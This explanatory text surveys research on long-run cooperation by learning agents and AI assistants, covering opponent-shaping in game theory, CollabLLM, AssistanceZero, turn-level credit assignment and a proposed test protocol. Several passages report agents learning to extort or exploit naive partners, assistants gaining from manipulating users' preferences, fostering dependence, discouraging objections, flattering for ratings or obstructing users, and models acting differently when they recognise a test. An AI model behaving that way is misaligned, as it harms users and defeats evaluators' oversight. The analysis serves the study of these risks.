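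Suppose each match has ten copies, and in one of them the agent gives up 1 point to reward its partner for cooperating. As a result, the partner cooperates slightly more, which earns the agent 0.2 more points in each of the ten copies of the next match. A method that includes only the copy where the agent made the move gives a total of −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 and discourages the move. The method of Meulemans and colleagues includes the later gains in all ten copies, which gives a total of −1 + 2 = 1 and encourages the move.

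#### Extortion and cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues first studied the prisoner's dilemma with simple strategies whose updates they could calculate exactly. When a learning-aware agent trained against naive learners, it learned to extort them. It rewarded them just enough to keep them cooperating and defected often enough to earn more than they did.

Two agents that had learned extortion became cooperative when they trained with each other. Each one's strategy still rewarded the other for cooperating more, but neither was as easy to exploit as a naive learner.

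Agents also learned to cooperate in a mixed group of short-sighted naive players and far-sighted learning-aware ones, even if they started by always defecting. In a group with only learning-aware agents, they kept defecting against each other. Meulemans and colleagues explain that such agents don't see each other learn between matches, so they can't discover that their own behaviour affects what a partner learns.

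Neural networks trained from experience showed the same pattern. The networks were not told which kind of partner they faced, so they had to infer it from the partner's moves. They extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other. An earlier learning-aware method, M-FOS, led the whole group to defect, apparently because it gave too much weight to rewards in the current match.

The last test was CleanUp-lite, a game in which two players collect apples that grow faster when a nearby river is clean. Cleaning takes time away from collecting, so each player would prefer the other to do it. Players can also "zap" each other, which freezes the victim for a while. Two learning-aware agents zapped each other less and shared the cleaning more fairly than agents trained with earlier methods. A learning-aware agent paired with a naive one left most of the cleaning to its partner.

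Looking further ahead can also reduce cooperation. LOLA, a method that Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, simulates some of the partner's future learning steps and uses the result to choose its own update. Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA agents cooperated when they simulated a few steps, but when they simulated many, each tried to extort the other and both did badly. The simulated partner still resembles the real one, which resists extortion, after a few steps, but after many it has become a naive learner that gives in.

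These agents trained with partners that learned in a similar way to the partners in the tests, so the results don't conflict with the theorem that no algorithm can learn to cooperate with every open-ended partner. It is unclear whether the agents would cooperate with people, who don't update their strategies in batches.

#### One match or the whole sequence

In the neural-network experiment, the learning-aware agents rarely defected in the early matches with a naive partner but exploited it towards the end. Scoring one match can therefore give a very different result from scoring the whole sequence.

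Suppose a sequence has ten matches, with the paper's payoffs of 2 for defecting on a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Both players cooperate in every round of the first five matches. In the last five, the naive partner still cooperates in every round, but the agent defects in half the rounds.

| Evaluation window | Agent's cooperation rate | Agent's average payoff | Partner's average payoff |
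|---|---|---|---|
| First match | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Last match | 50% | 1.5 | 0 |
| All ten matches | 75% | 1.25 | 0.5 |

An observer who sees only the first match will think the agent is an ideal partner. The agent's own score of 1.25 for the sequence is also misleading, because it is higher than the 1 the agent would have earned by cooperating throughout. An observer needs both players' payoffs for each match to see that the agent's gain came at the partner's expense.

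Even so, the partner is better off than under mutual defection, which pays 0. In CleanUp-lite, naive learners also earned more with these agents than with agents trained by earlier methods, although they did more of the cleaning. Whether this counts as cooperation depends on whether the baseline is mutual defection or a fair partner.

### Telling language models to think of the long run

A designer can remind a language model to look further ahead. In *SODE*, such a reminder kept cooperation with a generous partner high, but cooperation with an extortionate one still collapsed.

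The collapse may look like good long-term judgement, but refusing to cooperate with an extortionist can lower an agent's total. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player can use a fixed strategy to claim a larger share of the gains from cooperation. In the standard game, for example, an extortionist could cooperate with these probabilities:

| Last round | Probability that the extortionist cooperates |
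|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortionist cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the agent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the agent always cooperates, it averages about 1.91 points a round and the extortionist averages 3.73. If the agent always defects, both soon get 1 point a round, so the agent scores almost twice as much by cooperating.

If the extortionate partner in *SODE* used a fixed strategy of this kind, a longer planning horizon should have made the models cooperate more with it. The collapse in cooperation would then be evidence that the reminder did not lengthen their planning horizon. The models may have been unwilling to accept unfair treatment, or failed to work out that defecting would leave them worse off.

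Refusing extortion makes more sense if the extortionist can learn. The agent gives up some points now, but the extortionist may learn that extortion no longer raises its score and offer better terms. A language model that can't determine whether its partner is fixed or learning has no easy way to decide whether to refuse, and a general reminder to consider the long run doesn't provide that information.

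Older evidence also suggests that language models may ignore the length of the relationship. Kasberger and colleagues report that in an earlier version of their work, the models' cooperation rates did not change with the discount factor or the reward for cooperating. One of the models was a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so this is weak evidence about current systems. It would still be useful to vary the expected length of the game and see whether a model's behaviour changes.

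### Cooperating with people

Q-learners that need millions of rounds to learn to cooperate are no use to a person who will play only a few dozen. In *Cooperating with Machines* (2018), Jacob Crandall and colleagues designed a learning algorithm that could establish cooperation with people within a few rounds, and they let it exchange short, non-binding messages with its partner. With these messages, it cooperated with people about as well as people cooperated with each other.

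Messages can help when exploration looks like defection. A player who defects by accident can say so, and one who is punishing a defection can explain what would end the punishment. The Q-learners had to convey this through their moves. But because the messages are non-binding, a player can also use them to deceive, so they help only if the sender's later moves give the partner reason to believe them.

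Later experiments with people have mostly studied other questions. According to Kasberger and colleagues, Normann and Sternberg (2023) ran a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which one player might be a pre-programmed algorithm. Werner (2022) had people set prices in a market against other people or against algorithms that had already learned to do so, and found that the algorithms could be more collusive than people. In that market, successful cooperation between sellers means higher prices for customers.

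Kasberger and colleagues compared people who played with people to algorithms that played with algorithms, and left mixed pairs to future work. Their results therefore don't show how a Q-learner would do with a human partner. A person who tries to establish cooperation might teach the Q-learner to cooperate, but would probably give up long before it learned.

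## Designing and testing agents for long-run cooperation

People will not play millions of rounds with an assistant to teach it to cooperate, so developers do most of the training before release. They have to decide how long a stretch of interaction to reward, and how to test whether the assistant cooperates well over longer periods.

### Rewarding a reply or a whole conversation

Developers commonly train chat assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the assistant's replies, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. If they judge one reply at a time, the assistant in effect has a planning horizon of one round, because nothing that happens later in the conversation affects how a reply is judged.

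*COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code immediately, but the code also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. The other reply asks which method the user prefers and how to handle errors. A language model that rated the helpfulness of single replies preferred the one with code because it looked more complete. Both replies scored zero on code tests, because the first reply's program was wrong and the second had none.

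When a simulated user continued both conversations, asking a question first led to a much better result. In the conversation that began with a program, the user corrected some of the program's assumptions, but the final version was still wrong. The conversation that began with a question ended with code that passed every test. The benefit of an answer counts only if the whole conversation is rewarded, but this doesn't always favour asking, since a question about a clear request only wastes time.

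### How CollabLLM looks ahead

CollabLLM, which Wu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, is a way of training language models to consider the rest of the conversation. It estimates the value of each reply in four steps:

1. The assistant writes a reply.
2. A second language model plays a user with a particular goal, and the two continue the conversation for a few turns. They do this three times for each reply.
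3. Each continued conversation receives a score for its result and for the user's experience.
4. The average of these scores is the reply's *multiturn-aware reward*, and training makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

The score for a conversation is

task result + engagement − min(λ × tokens, 1)

The task result might be the share of tests that a program passes. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. The last term is a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). For coding and maths, λ is 0.0005, so an exchange of 100 tokens lowers the score by 0.05. A question of that length is worthwhile only if it raises the rest of the score by more than that. The penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens.

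Wu and colleagues tried continuing the conversation for one, two or three turns. Looking further ahead generally improved the results, and all three settings did better than rewarding only the immediate reply. They chose two turns to limit computation. Two turns are enough for the user to answer a question and the assistant to use the answer. But if an answer becomes useful only ten turns later, the assistant gets no credit for asking.

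#### Results with simulated users

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Simulated users wanted help writing an article, writing a program or solving a hard maths problem. The table compares the original model, the same model with an instruction to ask clarifying questions, and the version of CollabLLM that produced the paper's headline figures. The document score measures how similar the resulting article is to the one the user had in mind, on a scale of 0 to 100.

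| Measure | Original model | Instructed to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document score | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passes its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Correct maths answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Tokens per document conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| Tokens per coding conversation | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| Tokens per maths conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

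Wu and colleagues report that task performance improved by an average of 18.5% over the instructed model. This is a relative figure, so the rise from 12.5% to 16.5% in maths counts as 32%. All the models still failed most of the coding and maths tasks. Ratings of the assistant's interactivity rose by 46%, but this is weaker evidence because training rewarded a very similar rating.

CollabLLM also learned to ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, compared with 90% for the original. If failing to ask about an ambiguous question is as bad as asking about a clear one, the training helps only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous.

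#### The user study

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each worked with one of the three assistants for at least eight turns. The researchers report that CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6%. It reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model and by 15.6% compared with the instructed one, which often asked unnecessary questions. Among CollabLLM's users, 57% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, against 39% for the original model.

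People also rated the interaction every three turns. Between turns six and nine, ratings fell for the original model and rose for the other two assistants, so a test of only a few turns would have missed part of the difference. Eight turns is still a short interaction. One person complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given, which would be much more annoying in the third week of working together than in the first half hour.

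### Planning when the goal is uncertain

Laidlaw and colleagues trained AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant that worked out the right height of a wall, by treating house building as an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The human and assistant together gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each incorrect one. A standard reinforcement-learning method learned to build almost nothing in this game, apparently because most of its early blocks were wrong and it had to learn to predict the house while also learning to help build it.

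AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. A neural network estimates which block the user wants at each location and what she will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate sequences of moves and picks a move that works well on average across the houses she might want. It can therefore dig out the foundations when it knows little about the house, and leave the decorations until it knows more.

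Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with two methods that resemble the early stages of training a language model. One assistant predicted what a builder would do next and did it when it was confident. The other had the same training and then also learned to imitate an expert human assistant. The results with a simulated user were:

| Assistant | Blocks the user placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
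|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Laidlaw and colleagues explain that they did not compare against full RLHF because people would have had to judge single moves, and it is hard to say whether an assistant's step to the left was more helpful than a step up. Rewarding single replies has the same problem, but it is more extreme here because a step's value comes almost entirely from what it makes possible later.

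Sixteen people then built the same house several times, with different help each time. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The study is good evidence of adaptation within a task, but it is small and each person used the assistant for only one house, so it provides little evidence about a longer relationship.

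### Using slow feedback to choose between fast policies

CollabLLM and AssistanceZero both simulate the future. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) instead presents a method that learns from long-term results once they arrive. A video service knows within seconds whether a viewer clicks on a recommendation, but it may have to wait a month to see whether the viewer renews their subscription. There are too few renewals for the service to learn from them what to recommend each time.

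The method first uses the plentiful short-term feedback to train a set of policies. It then uses the scarce long-term feedback only to choose which policy to use with each person. For example, a chat service might use people's reactions to individual replies to train versions of an assistant that ask few, some or many questions. It would then need data on subscription renewals only to learn which version works best for each person.

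In a numerical example by Rastogi and colleagues, short-term feedback is enough to learn 49 of a policy's 50 parameters. The method then needs about 98% fewer long-term observations than learning all 50 from long-term feedback.

In one experiment, an assistant talked for five turns with simulated users such as a child or an expert. It used a satisfaction score for the whole conversation to learn how much weight to give helpfulness and harmlessness for each type of user. Over the five turns, it did better than assistants that used the same weights for everyone. Some replies that were acceptable on their own made the whole conversation worse. In another experiment, a simulated recommender earned rewards on three timescales, and the policy that did best on the shortest timescale did poorly on the other two.

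The method needs no forecast of what the user will do, which is an advantage when the relationship lasts for months. However, all the long-term feedback in these experiments was simulated. The method also treats each new situation as independent of what the assistant did before, so it cannot represent a user whose trust has declined. Rastogi and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

### Giving credit to individual turns

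Suppose a travel assistant asks a good question, misreads the answer and then corrects its mistake. If the final booking is right, a reward for that result gives all three turns the same credit. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats the user's next message as evidence about what the assistant has just done.

The FACA method runs several conversations that start from the same request. An assistant turn scores +1 if the user then confirms, finishes or supplies the information the assistant asked for. It scores −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges the proposal or has a change of mind, and 0 if the reply is vague. FACA compares this score with the scores at the same point in the other conversations, standardises the difference and adds half of it to the credit for final success.

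Suppose two of four conversations succeed. The credit for final success is 1 for each success and −1 for each failure. After the first turn, three users react favourably and one objects, though the objecting user's conversation later succeeds. The standardised scores for these reactions are 0.58 for each favourable one and −1.73 for the objection.

| Final result | User's reaction | Credit for the first turn |
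|---|---|---|
| Success | Favourable | 1.29 |
| Success | Objection | 0.13 |
| Failure | Favourable | −0.71 |

The reactions are especially useful when all the conversations in a group succeed or all fail, because their final results don't distinguish them. This happened in 39% of groups for the smaller of two models and 31% for the larger.

Zhao and colleagues tested FACA on nine sets of customer-service tasks, against the same training with credit for the final result only. Average success rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for the smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the larger. Most of this came from the two telecom sets, as becomes clear when they are averaged separately:

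| Model and tasks | Final result only | With users' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, telecom | 30.3% | 47.4% |
| Smaller model, other seven sets | 35.9% | 38.6% |
| Larger model, telecom | 38.5% | 83.2% |
| Larger model, other seven sets | 43.7% | 44.0% |

Zhao and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Telecom customers carry out steps on their own phones and report what happened, so their next message shows whether the instruction worked. Airline customers often can't see whether the assistant changed their bookings correctly. In a smaller check, the improvement disappeared when reactions were random or matched to the wrong turns.

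Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, train a second model to predict the final result from the whole conversation, rather than relying on users' reactions. They use this model to estimate how much each turn contributed and divide the reward accordingly. With one common training method, this raised accuracy in maths tutoring from 29.1% to 32.5% and the document score from 37.4 to 44.8. Human experts picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations, and the estimates matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with about 16 expected from guessing. The study also used simulated users.

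### How long a simulated user stays realistic

An assistant trained with a simulated user learns to cooperate with the simulation. CollabLLM instructs its simulated user to be vague early in the conversation to save effort. Questions are more useful with such a user than with someone who explains herself clearly, which may be partly why CollabLLM asks too many.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked their simulated users against people before choosing which simulated user to use. They recorded five people building 18 houses, some alone and some with an expert's help, and compared how much of a house the people and each simulated user had built after ten minutes.

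| Builder | Share of the house after ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Real people | 80% |
| Model that plans to maximise reward | 100% |
| Model that imitates people | 41% |
| Model that combines planning and imitation | 75% |

The model that only planned was too efficient and predicted people's moves badly, while the one that only imitated people was too slow, probably because its small errors accumulated. Assistants trained with a model that combined planning and imitation generally worked best with the other simulated users, including ones they had not trained with.

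Errors also accumulate in simulated conversations. If a simulation has a 95% chance of correctly predicting a user's reaction in each turn, and its errors are independent, it gets two turns right 90% of the time but fifty turns right only 8% of the time. CollabLLM's short look-ahead therefore limits accumulated error as well as computation. As with the planners that had little experience of their environment, looking further ahead with a poor model can make decisions worse.

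People also change in response to the assistant. In *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025) imagine a team leader, Alice, who spends weeks teaching an assistant to be considerate, but it keeps sending curt messages and ignoring her colleagues' personal constraints when it assigns work. The colleagues stop mentioning their constraints, the assistant doesn't ask about them, and Alice eventually gives up on it.

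The example is hypothetical, and Çelikok and colleagues support it with theory rather than user data. But it illustrates a real weakness of training on conversations between people. A human assistant would probably have listened earlier, so such conversations may contain few examples of colleagues who have stopped saying what they need. The AI assistant's own behaviour can therefore create a situation that was rare or absent in its training data.

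A drop in corrections can make a bad assistant look good. If a user corrects ten mistakes in the first week and two in the fourth, the assistant may now make only two mistakes, or it may still make ten and she has stopped correcting eight of them. The record of corrections is the same either way, so a tester needs to compare the assistant's work with what the user wanted, by asking her or having an independent person check.

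### Does looking further ahead reward manipulation?

An assistant that plans for a long relationship has more to gain from influencing what its user wants or says she wants. In Armstrong's delivery example, the robot gains 0.08 on average by forcing the customer to say "home" before one delivery. If one forced answer settles all later deliveries, the gain is 0.8 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 8 with a discount factor of 0.99.

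Christiano replied that this gain exists only if the designer has specified the robot's model wrongly, and Armstrong responded that the robot's model of people may well be wrong. So they disagree about whether it is safe to assume the model is right.

Christiano seems to have the better argument about a delivery address, since the robot can't change where the customer wants the item. But Wu and colleagues point out that people often begin a conversation with only a rough idea of what they need. For example, a writer may discover which tone she wants by reading the assistant's drafts. Her final preference then depends partly on the assistant, so the assistant would be wrong to model it as fixed from the start.

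The training methods differ in how much they reward such influence. CollabLLM's task score compares the result with a goal that the simulated user had before the conversation, so persuading her to want something else doesn't raise the score. Such persuasion could still raise the engagement rating, which isn't tied to that goal. A method that rewards subscription renewals gives the same reward whether a person stays because she is satisfied or because she has become dependent on the service.

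FACA penalises a turn after which the user challenges the assistant or changes her mind. An assistant could avoid the penalty by explaining itself better, but also by discouraging objections. The share of favourable reactions rose from 70% to 83% during training, and either behaviour could explain the increase. Zhao and colleagues limit the weight of reactions so that the final result counts for more, and they acknowledge that this reduces the risk without removing it.

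A small change to the reward can give an assistant a reason to obstruct the user. While trying to make the standard method work in Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by preventing the user from placing blocks so that it can place them instead.

### Why the task reward is not enough

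People may not want the teammate that scores highest. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer and colleagues (2025) found that people preferred AI agents that were considerate of their actions over agents that only maximised performance. An agent that rushes to do everything can earn a high shared reward and still leave its partner with nothing worthwhile to do.

When users can choose whether to return, their choices also affect an agent's total reward. Suppose one agent earns 10 points per session and 80% of its users return after each session, while a more considerate agent earns 9 points and 95% return. The first agent averages 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 sessions per user, for a total of 50 points, and the second averages 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 sessions, for a total of 180 points. A test with a fixed number of sessions would rank the first agent higher.

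Maximising users' ratings isn't necessarily the right goal for developers, because people sometimes dislike help that makes them think, as in the Othello study, and flattery may raise ratings without improving anything. It is better to report the task result, people's ratings and whether they continue as separate figures, since a single total hides which of them changed.

### A test protocol

A test of long-run cooperation could combine these lessons as follows.

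1. *Fix several evaluation windows in advance.* For an office assistant, these might be the first task, the first week and the first three months. One window should match how long people will really use the assistant. If developers choose the window after seeing the results, they can pick the one in which their assistant looks best.
2. *Publish the score for every session as well as the average.* Readers can then calculate adaptation regret for any window, and see whether performance was still improving or had begun to decline at the end.
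3. *Use unfamiliar partners.* They should include people, and simulated users from a different language model than the one used in training. Otherwise a good score may only mean that the assistant has learned the habits of one simulation.
4. *Use partners that adapt.* One simulated user could stop giving information after the assistant ignores three corrections. Another could change her goal halfway through, and a third could gradually learn the assistant's habits.
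5. *Count the costs to the user.* These include the time she spends reading, answering questions and correcting mistakes. When she wants to learn, testers should also measure what she can do without the assistant.
6. *Record the user's goals before she starts.* If they later change, testers can ask her why, without the assistant present, and whether she is glad of it.

Some of these steps are expensive. A three-month study with people is likely to be small, and the assistant may be obsolete before the study ends. A reasonable compromise is to run many long tests with simulated users and a few with people, and check whether the simulations predict people's behaviour as accurately in the last sessions as in the first. If they don't, results from later simulated sessions deserve little weight.

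Testers also need to know who adapted. A rising score might mean that the assistant has learned about the user, that she has learned to work around its faults, or both. Exchanging partners at the end helps to separate these. Suppose an assistant and a user have worked together for a month, and the testers then measure these four pairs on similar tasks:

| Pair | Score |
|---|---|
| New user, assistant with no memory of anyone | 60 |
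| New user, assistant with a month's experience of someone else | 65 |
| Experienced user, assistant with no memory of her | 80 |
| Experienced user, assistant that has worked with her for a month | 90 |

The pair improved by 30 points, from 60 to 90. The user's experience alone accounts for 20 of those points and the assistant's for 5, so the remaining 5 come from what they learned about each other. Someone who saw only the total might credit the assistant with an improvement that came mostly from the user. The exchange also shows that she would lose 10 points if a software update erased the assistant's memory.

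### Testing the components separately

The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes testing agents' capabilities and propensities separately instead of staging dilemmas. A capability is what an agent can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice.

For an assistant like Alice's, a developer might test capability by showing it three corrections and asking what rule they share. To test propensity, the developer could then give it a new task without mentioning the rule and check whether it follows the rule. An assistant that passes the first test and fails the second understands the corrections but doesn't act on them. From her experience alone, Alice couldn't tell whether the assistant had failed to understand the corrections or failed to act on them, and the developer would need to fix the two problems differently.

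Such tests are also short, so developers can repeat them for each new version. Their results may also apply to more situations than a score from one particular game. But good results on each component don't guarantee a good relationship. Suppose an assistant has to understand, remember and apply each correction, and has a 95% chance of succeeding at each step. If the steps are all independent, it handles one correction properly 86% of the time, but twenty in a row only about 5% of the time.

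That calculation still leaves out how people react to the failures. If users stop giving corrections after the second one that goes wrong, it doesn't help that the assistant could have understood the next eighteen. Component tests can't detect this unless someone has included users' withdrawal as a component. A long test with adaptive partners can reveal it even when nobody predicted it, at least if some of the partners are people.

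The two approaches therefore work best in sequence. Developers can use component tests to find and fix specific faults, then use long tests to check whether the components work together. If a long test goes badly, its record can help them choose which component to examine next. Neither approach solves the Foundation's other worry, that a language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Ordinary work over several weeks is probably harder to recognise as a test than a prisoner's dilemma, but a model could still recognise it if a simulated user repeats the same phrases every day.
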